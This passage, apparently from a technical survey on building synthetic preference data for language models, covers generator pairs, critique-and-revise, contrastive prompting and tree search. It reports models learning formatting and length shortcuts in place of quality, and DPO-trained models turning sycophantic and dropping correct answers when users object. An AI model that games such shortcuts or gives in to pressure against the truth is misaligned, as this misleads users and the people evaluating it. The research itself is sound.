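Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of responses and the rejected model in 30%, independently of each other. A simple rule can try to identify the chosen response by picking the one with bullet points, or picking at random if both or neither have them. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the rule is right in all of these. Both or neither have them in another 38%, and the rule is right in half of these, or 19% of all pairs. It therefore identifies the chosen response in 75% of pairs without assessing their quality.

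More data from the same two models doesn't shrink this bias. It may also not show up in overall averages. If the model that writes the chosen responses uses more bullet points in maths and fewer in chat, the differences may cancel out across the dataset, but the policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject. With a varied pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points are a weaker predictor of which response is chosen. They still predict it to some extent if better models generally use more of them.

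To test this, Curci and colleagues took a dataset made for OLMo 2 1B using a pool of models and a judge. They kept the prompts and regenerated the responses with five strong-weak pairs of models. They also tried nine models without a judge, sorting them into three tiers by benchmark scores and drawing each pair from two tiers. The table shows the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

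| Model trained | Judged pool | Single pair, average of five | Best single pair | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

The judged pool was clearly better for three of the four models. Using nine generators beat the average single pair for the same three models, but the best single pair for only two. Much of the benefit was in instruction-following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on grade-school maths.

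The training curves suggest that single pairs did badly because the policy learned shortcuts for telling the two responses apart. It learned to rank them correctly about 27 percentage points more often than with the judged data, yet its benchmark scores hardly improved. Length was one obvious shortcut. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs from the Qwen3 generators and 87% from Gemma 2, compared with 55% in the original data. But pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias and still mostly fell well short of the judged data.

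Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses to grade-school maths problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols that mark a final answer. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, where 50% is guessing. The classifier reached 83% on an OLMo 2 pair of generators and 100% on another pair. With the second pair, a policy could learn to rank the responses perfectly from their formatting, without learning any maths.

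This doesn't prove that style caused the poor results, since Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and train again. The judged data also differs from the single pairs in both its generators and its judge, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier successes. Preferring Qwen3 32B's responses over Qwen3 0.6B's raised the Olmo 3 Instruct model's average by 5.7 points but OLMo 2 1B's by only 0.7, so the outcome depends on more than the generators. The trained model's size and earlier training may matter, and the two teams used different benchmarks.

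Adding generators can also make results worse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3 8B on strong-weak pairs from several model families. Training on all the pairs together gave worse results than the best single family, and training on one family after another left the model worse than before. Training on each family separately and then merging the learned changes raised the average by 6.8 points on reasoning tasks and 7.3 on search tasks, 2.1 and 4.3 points more than the best single family.

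### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Strong-weak pairs can also pass on a behaviour that hardly appears in the text. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

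For Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. Training on the strong-weak pairs alone raised it to 35%. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

The sycophancy likely comes from the difference between the two generators. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from nine models in three families, and compared each student's sycophancy with the log of the ratio of the chosen model's sycophancy rate to the rejected model's. This log-ratio explained 76% of the variation among the students. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects the gap in ability, and the correlation can't fully separate the effect of sycophancy from that of ability.

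Swapping the labels gives stronger evidence that the contrast between the two models' responses matters. When Qwen3 0.6B's responses were chosen over Qwen3 32B's, the student's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%, far below where it started. With the original labels, SFT on the chosen responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so imitation accounts for only part of DPO's effect. Six other preference methods, including SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

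The text of the pairs seems, if anything, to discourage sycophancy, so someone reading them would probably not notice anything wrong. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and the assistant doesn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Blank and colleagues had a model rate how far each response agreed with the user's stance, and the chosen responses agreed slightly less often than the rejected ones, 5.9% against 6.4%. When only one response accepted a false claim by the user, it was the rejected one 89% of the time.

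Filtering the data didn't reduce sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues measured how DPO changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then removed the 60,000 pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the way most similar to that change. In earlier work, the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% after dropping 30,000 pairs. The signal seems to be spread thinly through the whole dataset. About 75,000 random strong-weak pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect.

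The choice of generators had a similar effect in Tülu 3. DPO on its original judged data slightly lowered sycophancy, but when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and regenerated the responses with the two Qwen3 models, DPO on the new data more than doubled it. They tested only this one form of sycophancy, in students with 7 or 8 billion parameters from two model families.

One recommendation is to have models that are about equally sycophantic write the chosen and rejected responses, which in practice may mean having a judge select from a large pool. A team that prefers a fixed pair of models can test both for unwanted habits before generating any data. It can also train a style-only classifier on the finished pairs, which takes very little computing. A small trial of preference training is a less reliable check because sycophancy grows with the number of pairs, so a trial on a few thousand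 could look harmless.

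## Improving responses by critique and revision

Critique-and-revise can improve a response by having a model criticise it and then rewrite it, whereas sampling and judging can only pick from responses already written. The original and the rewrite can then form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen response. This assumes that the rewrite is better, which is often true when the model knows what to look for but much less reliable when it doesn't.

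### Constitutional AI's first stage

Constitutional AI has two training stages, and only the supervised one uses critique and revision. Bai and colleagues began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written about 42,500 of these and a model had written the rest. Each prompt went through the same steps:

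1. The model answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
2. An instruction asks the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the idea and gives the reasons.
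4. The revision replaces the original answer, and the model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has written four revisions.

Each pair of critique and revision instructions expresses a written principle. The team wrote 16 of these and drew one at random for each revision. They also showed the model worked examples, because it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

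Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious to a reader. A preference model trained on human labels scored each further revision higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The researchers warn that these scores are less reliable when they are high. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, though they expected it to make the revisions more varied.

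"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also tested asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Much of the improvement seems to come from the instruction to revise. The researchers kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

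The preference pairs come from the later reinforcement learning stage, not this one. In that stage, the fine-tuned model writes two new responses to each prompt, neither a revision of the other, and another model compares them.

### From a draft to a preference pair

To create a preference pair, a pipeline keeps both the draft and its revision, such as two answers to the prompt "Which years are leap years, and why?"

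| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go around the Sun, so the calendar usually adds a day every four years. Any year divisible by four is a leap year. |
| Principle | Identify any factual errors in the response. |
| Critique | The last sentence is wrong. A year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. |
| Revision | The Earth takes about 365¼ days to go around the Sun, so the calendar usually adds a day every four years. Any year divisible by four is a leap year, except for years like 1900 that end in 00 and are not divisible by 400. |

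The revision becomes the chosen response and the draft becomes the rejected one. The critique isn't part of the pair.

The main argument for such pairs is that the two texts differ mainly in the fault that the revision repaired. DPO shows why this matters. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

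Both responses in the example begin with the same 30 words. Those words add the same amount to $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, so they cancel in the loss, and the model learns only whether to stop after "leap year" or add the exception. Two answers written separately would differ almost from the start, and a single label would cover every difference in tone, order and layout as well as the error. However, the correction has the side effect of making the chosen response 50% longer than the draft.

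### rDPO and revisions that fail

Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, used the open model Mixtral to build preference pairs for a method called rDPO. Mixtral answered harmful requests, then criticised and revised its answers. About 18% of the revisions still failed a safety check, so labelling every revision as the better response would have introduced errors into the data.

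rDPO deals with this by having an outside model score both responses. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that the revision beats the draft according to the policy's implied rewards, which is $\sigma(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l)$ in DPO. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\tau \log \hat p - (1-\tau)\log(1-\hat p)$$

The weight $\tau$ depends on the two scores. One version uses the revision's share of the total score, so scores of 4 and 1 give $\tau = 0.8$, and the pair stops affecting training once $\hat p$ reaches 0.8. The other sets $\tau$ to 1 if the revision scores higher and to 0 otherwise. Setting $\tau$ to 0 reverses the label, so as written, this rule also reverses the label when the scores are tied.

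Gallego trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the safety data. The table shows what percentage of their answers to test prompts GPT-3.5 classified as safe.

| Method | OpenHermes 2.5 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4 | 3 |
| Critique and revise when answering | 65 | 90 |
| SFT on the revisions | 46 | 40 |
| SFT on filtered revisions | 73 | 63 |
| DPO, revision over draft | 94 | 86 |
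| rDPO | 98 | 96 |

Most of the gain over SFT comes from contrasting the revision with the draft, which plain DPO already does. The outside scores add 4 to 10 points, but GPT-3.5 supplied them too, so the test may favour rDPO. In a separate experiment on resisting role-play, GPT-4 also rated the answers, and rDPO's lead over DPO was small, 4.82 against 4.70 out of 5.

Fixing one fault can make a response worse in another way. When Gallego used revisions to make a model's feedback on arguments less sycophantic, the share of answers with the top score for objectivity rose from 17% to 83%, but GPT-4's rating of the feedback's quality fell from 4.60 to 4.10.

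### Small revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested the argument for small differences more directly. In their method, CLAIR, the policy writes a draft and a stronger model improves it, changing as little as possible. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote drafts for 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised them.

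They compared this with three other ways of building pairs from the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo judged two responses from the policy. In the second, the pair came from UltraFeedback's existing judged responses. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer that was always preferred to the policy's. The overlap column gives the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. The other columns show the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each change is the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run, so all are optimistic.

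| Pairs | Overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best method, June | Best method, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Policy's own responses, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| UltraFeedback responses, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answers preferred | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

The comparison between the first and last rows is the best evidence for revisions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both rows, but DPO made the policy worse only when those responses were new answers rather than revisions.

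The case against ordinary judged pairs is weaker. CLAIR's large gain in June required a different loss, APO-zero, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed for chosen responses that are better than the policy's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$$

Under DPO, the probability of a good revision can still fall. APO-zero has separate terms for raising the revision's probability and lowering the draft's. With DPO, the policy's own judged responses did better than CLAIR's revisions in both versions of the test. They also did better on AlpacaEval 2, where judged responses raised the score by 7.6 points and revisions by 5.1, each with its best training method.

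The revisions weren't especially minimal either. They had a 43% overlap with the original responses, only slightly more than the 39% between two separate responses from the same policy. CLAIR mostly seems to offer a better chosen response that still resembles the policy's own writing.

### Whether revisions have their own style

Because the reviser writes every chosen response and the policy writes every rejected one, any habit of the reviser's predicts the label, just as it does when a fixed stronger model writes every chosen response. SynPO's trained improver may have the same weakness. Small edits leave fewer of these clues, but the same small clue can still appear in thousands of pairs.

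CLAIR's data shows signs of this. Before training, the policy gave the drafts a high probability and the revisions a low one, as it did with the new answers from GPT-4 Turbo. DPO on the revisions also lengthened the policy's answers by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on its own judged responses. Some of the added text may be useful, but the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose less.

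Zhang (2025) repeated Constitutional AI with Llama 3 8B in *Constitution or Collapse?*. The process cut the success rate of attacks from 71% to 42% but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.05 to 5.46. Many of the revisions ended in repeated emojis, and the final model sometimes repeated cheerful closing sentences over and over. The model learned this pattern during SFT, before it saw any preference pairs, so removing the drafts would not have prevented it. Zhang recommends cleaning the revisions before training on them.

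### Asking for a better and a worse response

A pipeline can also create deliberately contrasting responses without writing a critique. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a model the same conversation twice, with a note in one copy asking for a harmless response, for example, and a note in the other asking for a harmful one. The response to the "harmless" note becomes the chosen one, so no judge is needed. The two notes should differ as much as possible in the target trait and as little as possible in everything else, to avoid introducing other differences between the responses.

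RLCD worked best when the model was too weak to judge responses. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model writing the data, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with RLCD to one trained on ordinary AI-judged pairs in 85% of comparisons on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model writing and judging, it preferred the RLCD policy in 60% of comparisons on harmlessness and 48% on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues also had the model relabel RLCD's responses. The original labels gave clearly better results than the new ones at the smaller size and about equal results at the larger size.

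*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that asking for a good response doesn't guarantee one, so its method adds a step in which the model scores both responses. The objection seems fair, because RLCD's preference models matched human harmlessness labels only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the preference label before generating the second response. After a model writes one response, the pipeline selects whether the second should be better or worse. The model then rewrites the first response to match that label, using a list of qualities such as relevance and completeness. To make a summary worse, for example, it might leave out a main point and change a fact.

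Making some responses worse on purpose also weakens the link between style and label. Suppose the rewriting model ends 80% of its texts with an offer of further help, while only 20% of first responses end that way. If every rewrite is an improvement, the offer alone identifies the chosen response in 80% of pairs. If half of the rewrites are deliberately worse, the offer is equally common in chosen and rejected responses and doesn't predict the label. Traits that result from improving or worsening a response, such as extra length in improved responses, can still predict it.

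The table shows how often a small reward model, Gemini Nano-1, matched held-out preference labels after training on each dataset's original pairs plus synthetic ones.

| Synthetic pairs added | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| Two responses, model judge | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| West-of-N | 60.9 | 88.3 | 75.0 |
| RLCD | 64.1 | 88.7 | 76.6 |
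| RMBoost | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |

RMBoost's lead over RLCD is often small. With the slightly larger Nano-2 and synthetic data alone, RLCD led by less than a point on all three datasets. RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD. Replacing RMBoost's list of qualities with a plain request for a "good" or "bad" response lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points, so much of its benefit comes from telling the model what to change. Dropping the final quality check lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

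Another approach is to ask the model for a response that merits a particular score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, prompted Mistral 7B for a response worth 10 out of 10, then for one worth 3. They did this because the model was a poor judge, giving more than 80% of responses a 4 out of 5. They trained in three rounds and raised the lower score each time, which made the rejected responses harder to tell from the chosen ones. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.5% to 25.9%, compared with 23.7% when the lower score stayed at 3. When the model judged its own responses instead, the win rate never exceeded 20.8%.

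The requested score sometimes leaked into the text, in phrases like "the 10-score answer", so the team filtered these responses out. Such a phrase would let the policy identify the chosen response from the phrase alone.

### When self-critique helps

A model may fail to improve a response because it can't find the fault or because it can't fix it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes using 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from law to mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and a response passes only if it meets them all. The team tested 34 models, giving each up to five attempts per problem.

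| Help given between attempts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first attempt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The requirements it had missed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

The models struggled mainly to find the faults, which favours critique prompts with specific principles over a general request to improve the answer. Models given half of the checklist fixed those items but still struggled with the others, so a narrow principle may leave other faults untouched. Small models also had trouble with the repairs. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30% even when told which requirements it had missed. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes.

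*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains from self-correction on tasks where a model can easily check its answer. One such task was finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to verify. The table shows what happened to the answers, as percentages of all questions. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

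| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | No change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 17.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 15.0 | 8.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | 74.0 |

These figures indicate how many preference labels would be wrong if a team always preferred the revision. Pairs from logical formulas would almost never reward a wrong answer over a right one, but pairs from Claude Haiku on BBEH would do so slightly more often than they would reward a right answer over a wrong one. In most pairs, both versions' final answers would be equally right or wrong, so the label would reflect only the reasoning and style. A team can avoid much of this by keeping only pairs in which a program confirms the improvement.

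Stronger models may gain less from reviewing their own answers. Gemini Pro's improvements were small, perhaps because it already corrects itself while reasoning. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models fixed 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did, and proposes that this is because stronger models' remaining errors are deeper. A model also can't supply a fact it doesn't know, and self-correction works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, as the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

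It can help to use a different model as the critic, or to train one for the job. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) trains a critic by rewarding it when its critiques lead to better revisions, without judging the critiques themselves. This method gave better critiques and revisions than earlier ones on five kinds of task, including summarization and code.

### Common failures and how to check for them

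- **Added length and hedging.** Compare the lengths of drafts and revisions, and count warnings and stock phrases in each. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found that one small model often added a warning but left the harmful content in place, so a safety check should look at the content itself.
- **Invented faults.** Run the critic on responses already known to be good and count how often it objects. Revising nearly everything is another warning sign. In a word game, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. Chacón Menke and Tan reduced false alarms by listing the kinds of harm to look for and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary".
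- **Missed faults.** Insert known errors into good responses and count how many the critic finds.
- **Revisions no better than the draft.** Have a separate judge compare the two in random order without knowing which is which, and drop pairs where the revision loses or ties. On prompts with checkable answers, count how many right answers became wrong.
- **A recognizable reviser.** Train a style-only classifier, like the one for strong-weak pairs, to tell revisions from drafts. If it succeeds easily, clean the text, ask for smaller edits, or have the reviser write some of the rejected responses too.

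## Searching a tree of responses or revisions

One revision often fails to repair a response, and a large batch of independent samples may not contain a good one. Best-of-N sampling uses the same amount of compute on every response, including those that go wrong in the first sentence. A tree search scores partial responses or revisions as it goes, continues from those that look promising and drops the rest.

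Some methods build a tree of partial responses. Each node is the beginning of a response, such as the first two steps of a calculation, and each of its children adds a possible next step. This suits reasoning, where one early mistake can make every later step wrong. Other methods build a tree of revisions, where each node is a complete response and its children are attempts to improve it. This suits prompts with several requirements, because a response that misses one may need only a small fix.

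Suppose a prompt has three requirements, and a response has an independent 20% chance of meeting each one. Only 0.8% of responses meet all three, so getting one takes 125 samples on average. Now suppose a judge can tell which requirements a draft misses, and each revision has a 20% chance of fixing one of them without breaking anything else. Getting a response that meets all three now takes one draft and 12 revisions on average. The saving depends on the judge never being wrong and on revisions keeping what already works.

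### Monte Carlo tree search

The usual way to search partial responses is Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaZero also used. It repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting from the prompt, the program moves down the tree, picking one child at each node, until it reaches a node it has not yet extended.
2. Expansion: the policy writes several possible next steps, which become new nodes.
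3. Evaluation: the program estimates the value of each new step, often by having the policy finish the response from there (a rollout) and scoring the result.
4. Back-up: the program uses the score to update the average of every node on the path back to the prompt.

Selection has to return to steps that have done well without neglecting steps it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the step $a$ with the highest value of

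$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the step's average score so far, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $p(a)$ is the probability the policy gives it. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose $c = 1$ and the policy gives steps A and B a probability of 50% each. A has averaged 0.7 over seven visits and B 0.5 over two. The rule gives A 0.7 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.89 and B 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1.0, so the search tries B again. B gets the larger bonus because two visits are weak evidence. If that rollout scores 0, B's average falls to 0.33 and the search goes back to A.

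### Pairs for single reasoning steps

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used such trees to build preference pairs for individual steps. Each level of a tree gives one pair. Among the children of one node, the step with the highest value is chosen and the step with the lowest value is rejected. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", both steps might follow the line "17 × 20 + 17 × 4", with "= 340 + 68" chosen over "= 340 + 58". DPO treats the question and the shared line as the prompt, so the label applies to the step that went wrong.

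The value of a step combined the correctness of the final answer with the policy's own estimate of whether the reasoning was right so far. The team also raised the DPO loss's assumed probability that a label was wrong when the search had visited the two steps about equally often. With six visits to the chosen step and two to the rejected one, that probability is 25%.

They compared step-level pairs with pairs of whole responses, using comparable computing for both. The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

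| Training | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Science exams | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Whole-response pairs | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Step-level pairs | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |

Training on pairs of steps and training on pairs of whole responses gave scores within about one point of each other on three of the four tests, and whole responses did better on one of those three. Steps had a large advantage only on the common-sense questions, where fine-tuning the model to answer without any reasoning scored higher still, at 79.3. Giving the search the reference solutions raised the competition maths score to 34.7, a larger gain than switching from whole responses to steps, and raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%.

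### SPaR: revising until the refiner approves

In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) search over revisions. They argue that independently sampled responses differ in too many irrelevant ways. If a prompt asks for a story that ends with a particular sentence, one sample may retell Little Red Riding Hood and another Hansel and Gretel, so the preference label reflects differences between the whole stories as well as their endings. In a controlled test, they built pairs in which only the chosen story contained the required sentences. Training on these pairs improved the model when the two stories were otherwise the same, but made it worse than before when the stories were different.

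SPaR uses two copies of one model, an actor that answers prompts and a refiner that judges and revises the answers. GPT-4o mini supplied the examples that first taught the refiner to do this. Each of three rounds then uses 10,000 prompts with several requirements:

1. The actor writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The refiner judges each answer five times, explaining which requirements it misses, and the majority verdict counts.
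3. Each failed answer becomes the root of a tree. The refiner writes several revisions in the light of its explanation and judges them in the same way. If none passes, it revises the revisions.
4. The revision that passes becomes the chosen response and the original failure the rejected one. DPO trains the actor on about 5,000 such pairs.
5. SFT trains the refiner on the judgements that agreed with the majority, and on the final step of each successful search, from the last failed version to the one that passed.

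The table gives average scores on IFEval for two models. Self-rewarding has a model judge its own independent samples, and meta-rewarding adds a judge of those judgements. SELF uses SFT to train a model on its own revised answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 57.5 |
| SPaR, after the initial SFT | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| SPaR, round 1 | 80.3 | 70.8 |
| SPaR, round 2 | 81.1 | 72.0 |
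| SPaR, round 3 | 81.8 | 75.5 |
| Self-rewarding | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| Meta-rewarding | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 74.0 |

All four methods used the same starting data and trained on nearly the same number of examples. SPaR beat self-rewarding by 2.5 points on Llama and 8.1 on Mistral. But SELF came within 1.5 points of SPaR on both models without using any rejected responses, so much of the benefit seems to come simply from revising answers.

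Removing the tree search lowered Llama's score on the strictest IFEval measure, the share of prompts with every requirement met, from 78.0 to 76.0. Removing the revisions altogether lowered it to 75.4. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the version without search had fewer pairs and lacked the hardest ones, which may explain part of the drop.

A test of revision alone gives better evidence because every method except the single attempt had the same computing budget. The table shows how often each method repaired a failed answer, according to GPT-4o and according to SPaR's own refiner.

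| Method | GPT-4o | SPaR's refiner |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.5% | 65.0% |
| Best of N revisions | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| One chain of revisions | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| Tree search | 79.0% | 90.5% |

Tree search scored five points higher than best-of-N when GPT-4o judged the results. The refiner was stricter than GPT-4o about single attempts but much more lenient about the results of a search. At least 11.5% of the tree's revisions passed the refiner's check but failed GPT-4o's. A search that stops when the refiner approves a revision will sometimes stop at one the refiner approved by mistake.

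### A tree with two levels

*Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) uses a much simpler tree. The policy writes half of the responses independently, and a reward model picks the best of them. The policy then writes the other half as revisions of that response, and the reward model picks the best of the whole set. The policy can also write a critique before revising, which helped some models but not others.

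The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the response that each method picked, before any training.

| Model | One response | 16 independent | 32 independent | Tree of 16 | Tree of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.1 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 35.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.6 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.9 |

For all three models, 16 responses in a tree beat 32 independent ones. The tree's independent drafts matter, because revising a single draft many times worked much worse. For one model, the best revision beat the best draft less than half the time. Using more than two levels helped only with larger samples.

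The effect on a trained model is less clear. Ye and Ng trained Llama 2 13B by SFT on the best responses. Against GPT-4's answers, the model won 43% of comparisons when trained on tree data and 39% when trained on independent samples drawn with the same style instruction, a difference of eight questions out of about 200. They didn't test the method with DPO, so the result concerns only the chosen response.

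*Multi-Agent Sampling* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search over whole responses from several models. For each new response, the search selects which model writes it and which earlier response to revise. With 160 responses per prompt from five large models, the best response had a 72.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Passing responses from model to model in a chain, without search, reached 70.0%, and sampling independently from the best single model reached 62.5%. Most of the gain over independent sampling therefore came from revising, and search added about two points.

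### How much search adds to preference pairs

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared tree search with independent sampling across 24 kinds of dataset in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write 48,000 prompts, each combining four to six requirements from a list of 23 that a program can check, such as an exact number of parentheses. They scored each response by the share of requirements it met, so the labels were free of a learned judge's errors.

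For rejection sampling, the policy (Llama 3.1 8B) generated 64 independent responses to each prompt, and the team kept pairs with the scores they wanted. For tree search, the policy generated four continuations at each node, down to a depth of five, and completed each continuation four times. Each pair came from two continuations of the same node, so both responses began with the same text. The team then ran DPO on equal numbers of pairs and prompts from each method.

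The table shows the results for prompts with four requirements when the chosen response met all of them. The last two columns are for a harder test, also with four requirements per prompt. Before training, the model scored 71.7 on IFEval and 27.8 on the harder test.

| Requirements the rejected response met | IFEval, independent | IFEval, tree | Harder test, independent | Harder test, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
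| 1 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 35.0 | 39.1 |

Tree search scored higher on IFEval in 19 of the 24 settings, with an average lead of 0.5 points across all 24. On the harder test, its average lead was 1.6 points. Preference training with either method raised scores by several times these margins. Kim and colleagues conclude that the difference doesn't justify the complexity of tree search in ordinary settings.

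The advantage depended on how much the two responses in a pair differed in quality. With prompts of four or five requirements, tree search gained an average of 1.5 points on IFEval when the chosen response met just one more requirement than the rejected one, and nothing when it met three more. A shared beginning removes irrelevant differences, which probably matters most when the relevant difference is small. Tree search also produced more of these close pairs than independent sampling, which produced more pairs with wide gaps.

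Wide gaps between the chosen and rejected responses generally trained better models. In another matched comparison of independent samples, the IFEval score fell from 79.2 to 74.1 when the rejected response met three requirements instead of one. The score barely changed when both responses met one fewer requirement, which supports Geng and colleagues' view that the gap matters more than the quality of the chosen response. Mixing wide and narrow gaps helped in some settings but not others.

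Harder prompts didn't help either. With independent samples and the same gap, training on prompts with four requirements gave 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 77.8 for prompts with six. Even on test prompts with six requirements, training on four was better in three of four comparisons. Very hard prompts also yield fewer pairs, because the policy seldom produces a response good enough to be the chosen one.

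### What a tree costs

A tree with two branches at each node and three levels below the root has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 nodes to generate and judge. Best-of-8 also ends with eight candidates but has only eight responses to generate and judge. The table counts generated text in complete responses, assuming that each step of a partial response is a third of the whole.

| Method | Text generated | Judgements |
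|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tree of revisions | 14 | 14 |
| Tree of partial responses, judged directly | 4.7 | 14 |
| The same, with one rollout per unfinished node | 7.3 | 14 |
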